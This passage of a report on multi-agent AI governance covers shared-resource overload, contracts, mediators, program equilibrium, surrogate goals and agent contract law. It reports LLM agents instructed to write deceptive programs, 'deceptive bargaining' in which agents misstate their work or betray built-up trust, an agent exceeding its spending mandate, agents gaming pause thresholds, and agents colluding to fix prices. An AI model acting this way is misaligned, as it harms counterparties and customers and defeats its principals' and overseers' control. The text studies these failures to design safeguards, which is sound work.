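Johnson relies on Mori and Johnson's comparison to extend the claim to large models, so the evidence for it is weak. Larger models did better in GovSim, and more reasoning helped one of three models in the energy study. These results show that capability does not reliably prevent depletion or overload, but they do not show that capability causes them.

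### Cases outside simulations

In the closest real case, which Willis and colleagues cite, AI companies' crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) competed to collect training data for language models. Their traffic took down some small code-hosting sites, much as a deliberate attack would have. Each company gained from its own downloads, but the traffic harmed the sites and their other users. Crawlers generally follow fixed rules, though, so poor choices by AI agents probably didn't cause the outages.

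Similar failures happen without any AI. When a cloud service fails briefly, thousands of programs may repeat their requests at the same intervals because they follow the same retry rule. These bursts of requests can keep the service down after the original fault is gone. Engineers call this a retry storm.

Electricity users can also cause problems for a grid by disconnecting at the same time. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid almost at once in July 2024 after a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States. The centers' protective equipment had switched them to backup power, which left the grid with too much supply. Fixed settings, not AI agents, caused the switch.

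Operators of grid batteries already use software to decide when to charge them and when to sell power. If many of these programs rely on the same price forecast, they may all charge in the same cheap hour and drive up the price. AI agents would add to such risks if many institutions used the same model, or if the agents acted too quickly for people to intervene. Willis and colleagues give the example of AI assistants that share an online service with a limited request rate, where heavy use by many of them slows the service for all.

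### Prices and quotas

A price can make each user take account of the harm it causes to others. In the fishing example, a fee of 0.4 per boat raises the monthly cost of a boat to 0.6. The number of boats then stops growing at 40, where total profit before the fee is highest. The boats still make no profit, because the whole profit of 16 goes to whoever collects the fee. Users benefit only if the collector spends the money on them or returns it in a way that doesn't depend on how many boats they run.

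Prices can also ration fixed capacity. The depot could ask each agent for a bid, give the two charging points to the two highest bidders, and have both pay the third-highest bid. A winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so each agent does best to bid what a charging point is worth to its firm. Announcing a lower price for the night is riskier, because if all seven agents respond in the same way, the overload moves from the evening to midnight.

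Quotas limit use directly, but they have to change with the state of the resource. In GovSim's lake, 10 tons per agent is sustainable when there are 100 tons of fish, but only 6 tons when there are 60. In the energy study, 2.75 kWh per user was sustainable when the reserve renewed by up to 11 kWh per round. In the scarcest condition, the sustainable quota was about 2.3 kWh, and a quota of 2.75 kWh would have emptied the reserve in about ten rounds. Quotas also fail if a firm can get a second one by opening another account.

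Users might instead set their own limits, as Ostrom's communities did. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested this in a version of GovSim where five agents wrote and voted on rules. The agents could punish excessive catches, move resources between agents, or remove a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to support all five, the advantage disappeared. Some agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, but the group rejected those rules. An operator would therefore do better to agree on rules for a shortage before it occurs.

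A quota on total use does not prevent overload. Seven firms can each stay within a monthly allowance of charging hours and still overload the chargers by all arriving at eight in the morning.

### Reservations and random waiting

A reservation system can prevent overload by giving each firm two slots in every seven rounds. This uses both charging points in every round, and no firm gains by sending a van out of turn, since a third van would get −1. The fixed schedule works less well when the firms' needs change, so the operator would have to let them exchange slots and bill them for slots they book but don't use. Reservations also don't protect a renewable reserve if total bookings exceed what it can replace.

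Agents may be able to work out a schedule without talking if each has a different public label. In Yuan and colleagues' task with eight targets, labels such as "Leader" and "Follower" alone did not help. When the prompt also included instructions to derive a division of the work and take the part that matched the agent's label, the success rate rose to 99%. Seven firms could use the same method by numbering themselves.

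Agents that cannot identify one another can still avoid overloading a service if each waits a random time before retrying. Suppose 1,000 programs lose their connection to a service that can handle 200 requests per second. If all of them retry after exactly ten seconds, the service receives 1,000 requests at once and may fail again. If each waits a random time of up to ten seconds, about 100 requests arrive per second. Cloud engineers usually also lengthen the wait after each failed attempt.

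At the depot, if each agent sends its van with probability 1/7 instead of 2/7, overloads fall from 32% to 6.5% of rounds. The average number of charging points in use, counting overloaded rounds as zero, falls only from 0.90 to 0.79. But if the other six firms follow this rule, the seventh gains by sending its van every time, because it finds room in 79% of rounds. Random waiting therefore needs an operator that can enforce it, for example by ignoring requests that arrive too soon.

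The randomness should come from ordinary software, not the language model. Mori and Johnson found that randomly reversing some of the agents' final decisions kept their behavior more varied than relying on randomness in the models' text generation did. The programs also need different random numbers, because seven copies that start from the same number will all wait the same length of time.

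## Commitments, mediators and rules that prevent these failures

Random waiting at the depot works only if an operator can enforce it. Many of the other failures also involve promises that aren't binding. Both hospitals would gain from honest orders, but neither agent can commit to ordering honestly. In other cases, an agent tells the truth about its costs, but the other side has no reason to believe it. No single device solves every game, but institutions can use commitment devices to make promises binding and verification to make true claims credible.

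### Contracts with side payments

Suppose the two hospitals sign a contract stating that if one inflates its order while the other orders honestly, the first must pay the second 2.5. The payoffs then change as follows, with Hospital A's listed first.

| | Hospital B's agent: honest order | Hospital B's agent: inflated order |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A's agent: honest order** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
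| **Hospital A's agent: inflated order** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each hospital now does best by ordering honestly, whatever the other does, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect. If the contract works, neither hospital has to pay.

The contract works only if someone can tell an inflated order from an honest one and someone can collect the payment. Inflated orders are hard to identify when a hospital's needs really have risen. Both hospitals must also accept the contract. As Tewolde and colleagues recount, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each party promises them on its own.

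A smaller payment is enough to help in the agencies' stag hunt. If an agency that keeps the old format must pay 1 to an agency that moved alone, moving is worthwhile when the chance that the other will move is at least 1/3, instead of 2/3. Firms that prefer different formats can also use a payment to even out their gains. But side payments do little for a buyer and a supplier that hide their figures, because they disagree about how much one should pay the other.

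### Mediators

A mediator can act for the parties instead of changing their payoffs. For example, two hospitals could each let a purchasing service order for them under a published rule. The service orders honestly if both hospitals delegate, but if only one does, it inflates that hospital's order.

If its rival delegates, a hospital gets 3 by delegating too and at most 2 by ordering for itself. If the rival orders for itself, an inflated order is the hospital's best response anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than ordering alone, and sometimes better. The arrangement requires no payments, but both hospitals must trust the service to follow its rule, and the service must know what each hospital really needs.

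A hospital could misreport its needs, so a mediator that relies on private information has to make honest reports worthwhile. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits what it can then achieve. In the earlier example of a buyer and a supplier with hidden figures between 0 and 1 million euros, both do best to report honestly to a mediator with these rules:

- Complete the sale only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 250,000 euros.
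- Set the price at a third of the sum of the two figures, plus about 167,000 euros.

If the buyer's value is 600,000 and the seller's cost is 300,000, the firms trade at about 467,000, as they would with sealed offers. If the cost is 400,000, the mediator must refuse the sale, even though the firms' reports show that both would gain. If it made exceptions, the buyer would start to understate its value and the seller to overstate its cost.

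The mediator captures 84% of the possible surplus, the same as sealed offers, but neither firm has to work out a strategy, and a failed sale reveals less. Each firm learns only that the gap was too small, so it has less reason to reopen the talks.

### Reputation and lasting identity

Reputation allows firms to punish a cheat they have never dealt with. Suppose a firm plays the hospitals' game with a new partner every month. A share f of partners check its record and inflate their orders if it has ever cheated, and the rest always order honestly. A firm that always cheats gets 5 in the first month and an average of 5 − 3f after that. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is at least as good if:

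3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(5 − 3f)/(1 − δ), so δf ≥ 2/3

At a discount factor of 0.8, five in six partners must check.

A firm that can return under a new account escapes this punishment. If partners trust newcomers, cheating every month is worthwhile whenever a new account costs less than 2. Partners could distrust newcomers instead, but that would penalize honest ones.

A party can also build a good record with false identities. In a Sybil attack, it registers many accounts that vouch for one another. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, discusses these attacks in a report on multi-agent systems for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It cites security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. The institute suggests tying each agent to a verified principal, so that a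 reputation system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to one party. This should be easier for companies than for individuals because companies are already on public registers, although a company can create subsidiaries.

### Claims that an agent can prove

An agent can sometimes prove a claim, often by cryptographic methods, without revealing the figure behind it. For example, the Gradient Institute suggests certifying that a buyer has enough money without disclosing its account balance. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, a seller rejected profitable offers by falsely claiming that they were below its cost. The seller could not have proved this, and a buyer that knew such claims could be proved when true would have had reason to doubt it.

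Such proofs help only with facts that someone trustworthy has already checked. An auditor can certify last year's production costs, but it is much harder to certify what a machine will be worth to its buyer.

Optional proof may also pressure firms to reveal more than they want to. Suppose suppliers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and any supplier can prove its cost for free. Each wants the buyer to think its cost is high. A buyer that receives no proof might first assume an average cost of 0.5, so every supplier with a higher cost proves it. The buyer then estimates that the remaining suppliers average 0.25, and those above 0.25 prove their costs too. If this continues, nearly every supplier discloses its cost.

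### How the devices compare in tests

Besides repetition and reputation, Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators in the same four dilemmas. With both contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then decided whether to use the winner. The table compares these results with the earlier ones on the same scale, from universal defection (0) to universal cooperation (1). The last column shows the averages after simulated users had switched to better-performing models.

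| Arrangement | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences in their results mostly reflect how well the models used them. Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when it had correctly reasoned that delegating was best, and it scored only 0.24 in the games with a mediator.

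Contracts produced the highest average score but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. An institution could therefore sign a contract that raises the total and still gain much less than its counterpart.

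The agents were fairly good at designing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other side did. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good design was often enough. However, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model solved a stag hunt with the other devices but not with contracts, so a complicated device may confuse a weaker agent.

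These results show what the devices can do when enforcement is perfect. The software carried out every payment and every mediator's decision, and all the agents knew the payoffs. Real hospitals would have to detect inflated orders and collect the payments.

### Programs that read each other

Courts, mediators and record keepers are all third parties. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that agents can sometimes do without one if they can read each other's code. Suppose each hospital submits an ordering program that receives the text of the other's program before it acts. Both programs follow the same rule:

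- If the other program's text is identical to this one, order honestly.
- Otherwise, inflate the order.

Each hospital then gets 3. If Hospital B used any other program, A's program would inflate A's order and B would get at most 2. Neither hospital gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the parties choose programs instead of actions. Two programs that always inflate are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

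The rule is brittle, since one extra space would make the texts differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell proved that two such programs cooperate with each other if they are allowed to search for long enough proofs, even though each program's choice seems to depend on the other's.

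Both rules assume that each program sees all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when successful programs spread through a population.

### Tests with programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such code. The models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. If two hospitals' agents each read the other's program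 with 88% accuracy and their errors were independent, both would be right only about 77% of the time.

In a second test, copies of the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs in turn and could read the opponent's previous program before writing each one after the first. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

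At first the programs relied heavily on reading the opponent's code, but later versions mostly responded to the opponent's moves, as in an ordinary repeated game. Each match in the prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could do well by copying the opponent's last move without reading any code. The test therefore shows that models can write sensible strategies, but it is weak evidence that they would cooperate through program equilibrium when they meet only once.

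Simulated competition also gave mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either non-deceptive or deceptive agents. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those told only to maximize their payoff took over.

### Proving which program is running

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency. In practice, Hospital A could show its agent's prompt to Hospital B, but B could not tell whether the agent was running on it. A might send the agent another instruction afterward, or the developer might update the model. Even with the correct prompt, B could not be sure what the agent would do, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave in every negotiation.

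Hardware can solve part of this problem. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so an outside party could check that a particular model and prompt were running. But the hospital's staff could still place a second order by telephone.

Institutions can often bind an agent's actions more easily than the agent itself. If each hospital leaves a deposit with a neutral party, and simple software pays it out when an order breaks the agreed rule, the other side needs to check only that software, and the agent's prompt can stay private.

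### Commitment races

The ability to make commitments can also cause failures. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided commitment is merely useless. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no such commitment will lead both sides to cooperate. If one hospital bound itself to honest orders, for example, the other could safely inflate its own. In bargaining, however, a one-sided commitment can be very profitable, so both sides may rush to make one.

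Suppose two firms are dividing 100, and each wants to fix a minimum share of 60 before the other does. Each acts at a random moment within an hour and needs five minutes to learn what the other has done. If it learns in time that the other has fixed 60, it settles for 40. Both fix 60, and so get nothing, if they act within five minutes of each other. The probability is:

1 − (11/12)² ≈ 16%

But each firm wants to be first, which creates a commitment race. If both act within the first ten minutes instead, the probability rises to 1 − (1/2)², or 75%. The risk depends on how long it takes to see the other's commitment relative to how quickly both sides rush to commit, so faster AI agents would not necessarily help.

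### Safe Pareto improvements

Firms that cannot prevent a clash may still be able to reduce the harm it does. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider principals who have representatives play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to those instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

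Suppose two firms let their agents choose whether to demand 40 or 60. The payoffs are the same as in the game of minimum shares, except that if both agents demand 60, the firms go to court and each loses 30. The firms could agree never to sue and to walk away with nothing instead. But if the agents know that a clash no longer causes a loss, they may demand 60 more often. The firms can avoid this by telling both agents to treat walking away as a loss of 30. The table compares the results if the agents play the equilibrium in which each chooses at random.

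| Arrangement | Chance that both demand 60 | Each firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes lead to court | 1.6% | 48.75 |
| No lawsuits, and the agents count a clash as 0 | 4% | 48 |
| No lawsuits, but the agents count a clash as −30 | 1.6% | 49.2 |

A plain ban on lawsuits leaves both firms slightly worse off in this equilibrium. The third arrangement is better for both, whether or not the agents choose at random, because they act as they would have if clashes led to court and the only difference is that one outcome is less harmful.

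That argument needs several assumptions. The agents must play the relabeled game just as they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists this among the usual assumptions behind such proofs. Each firm must also believe that the other gave the agreed instruction. A firm could instead secretly tell its agent that clashes do little harm, so that the agent more often demands 60.

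Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. The promise not to sue meets this standard, but others can't see how an agent values a clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) examines a related problem, in which someone, such as a platform, sets the rules for a group of agents without knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

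### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a special case of this idea. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against a firm unless the firm leaves a market. The firm can give its agent a surrogate goal by telling it to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the firm suffers no harm if the rival carries out the threat.

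The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with both ordinary and surrogate threats and measured whether the agent responded to both in the same way. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much less well than training the model further or using three separate prompts. The first of these prompts detected a surrogate threat, the second translated it into an ordinary one, and the third responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the agent's behavior in other situations.

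The further training used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the comparison may not hold for current models. The experiment also tested only the threatened agent. A surrogate goal protects the firm only if the rival believes the agent has it, which again requires some way to prove what the agent is running.

### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) models bargaining in which an agent can commit to reveal its private information if the other side makes a suitable commitment in return. They prove that, under certain conditions, agents can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. This is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns parties that can misreport their private information, whereas agents in this model cannot falsify what they disclose.

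In the machine sale, both agents could reveal verified figures and split the gain equally, so the firms would trade at 500,000 euros instead of missing the sale. But some firms would do better by keeping their figures secret. A supplier with a cost of 100,000 euros would gain about 211,000 on average from sealed offers, but only 202,500 from mutual disclosure with an equal split. The buyer's agent would therefore have to commit to treating a supplier less favorably if it refuses to disclose.

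Each agent must also be able to verify the other's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that revealing a model's source code for this purpose may be impractical. Two firms could instead give a jointly chosen program access to their audited records, but that program would be a kind of mediator.

### Who can impose the rules

The Gradient Institute's report, published in August 2026, classifies deployments by how much governance the agents share. This largely determines which commitments, mediators and rules are available to an institution.

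| Setting | Who sets the rules | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organization runs every agent | That organization | Give all the agents compatible goals, inspect them and stop them |
| Several organizations accept common rules | The members together, or a platform | Require contracts, tests and monitoring, and run shared identity and reputation systems |
| Open environment | Nobody | Each organization can restrict its own agent, or deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards |

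A manager can resolve a stag hunt between two departments of one company by ordering both to cooperate. A buyer and a supplier with a standing agreement can write the rules into it. In an open environment, an agent may not know whom it is dealing with, so the institute advises treating every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile.

The institute lists controls for what it calls deceptive bargaining between organizations under common rules. In deceptive bargaining, agents misstate their position or the work they have done, or build up trust and then betray it when the stakes are highest. An organization can require human approval before its agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment. The common agreement can define acceptable conduct, name arbitrators and allow time to cancel. The shared infrastructure can provide binding commitments, reputation records and verifiable claims.

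For shared resources, the institute lists no controls that one organization can apply alone, because an organization that holds back will lose out to others that don't. The agreement can require every member to limit its agents' use or give the agents a sustainability goal, and to test the agents together in a simulation. The operator can add prices or quotas and automatically slow or pause use when the total gets too high. Enforced limits look safer than goals, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' agents drained their reserve despite a warning about its later capacity.

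The institute recommends keeping the thresholds for these automatic pauses secret so that agents cannot exploit them. However, secrecy also prevents agents that are trying to stay within the thresholds from planning for them.

### Gaps in the framework

The Gradient Institute says these controls could help in principle, and does not claim the list is complete. It also admits that much of the infrastructure is missing. Vendors may adopt incompatible standards, and no institution is yet responsible for making their identity systems work together. No organization can test the whole system alone, because it cannot see how the others built their agents. Shared test environments are still a subject of research. In open environments, there may be no authority to issue identities, and systems to monitor whole populations of agents do not yet exist.

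The report also leaves out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, but several of the failures above begin with the principals. If a firm tells its agent to demand 60, or to order twice what it needs, the agent is following instructions. Monitoring for agents that depart from their mandates would miss this, so the common rules would have to cover mandates as well as agents' conduct.

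### Contracts concluded by agents

Commitments between agents do little to prevent these failures if the institutions can disown them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law generally attributes its actions to whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

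The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its mandate. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a company that authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers and then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to pay more than $10,000. With a human employee, courts often ask whether the company gave the seller reason to believe that the employee had authority. Courts have not settled how this test applies to an AI agent whose limit the seller could not see.

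Pricing mistakes raise similar difficulties. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had wrongly canceled trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its individual offers in advance.

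Institutions can reduce these risks through their own agreements. The institute suggests that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before committing, and that deals take effect only after a cooling-off period. A long cooling-off period would help catch the agents' errors, but it would also weaken their promises, because a firm that can still cancel has not fully committed itself.

### Cooperation among suppliers

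Suppliers could use most of these devices against the hospitals. The price game between two suppliers has the same payoffs as the ordering game, so a contract that makes an undercutting supplier pay its rival 2.5 would keep prices high. A shared record of who has undercut whom would also help keep prices high, as would a mediator that sets both suppliers' prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could be used for collusion. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their model as collusion, so the extra cooperation that comes with transparency is a danger.

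The law removes some of these options. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, and a written contract is evidence against the firms that signed it. But software that holds deposits and pays them out automatically can enforce such an agreement without a court.

A procurement platform could instead restrict which parties can use each device together. It could enforce contracts between a buyer and a supplier but not between competing suppliers, and show hospitals each supplier's delivery record without showing suppliers one another's bids. Banning all agreements between rivals would go too far, because it could also stop two hospitals from agreeing to order honestly. The platform has to consider whom each agreement would hurt. Honest orders help the supplier plan its production, whereas an agreement among suppliers to keep prices high would hurt the hospitals.

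The Gradient Institute points out that firms usually benefit when their agents collude, so the common rules must require them to monitor for it. Members would share the data with the platform, which could look for synchronized price changes and suspend the agents involved. But a platform that earns a percentage of each sale also gains from higher prices, so the hospitals or a competition authority should be able to inspect the data too.
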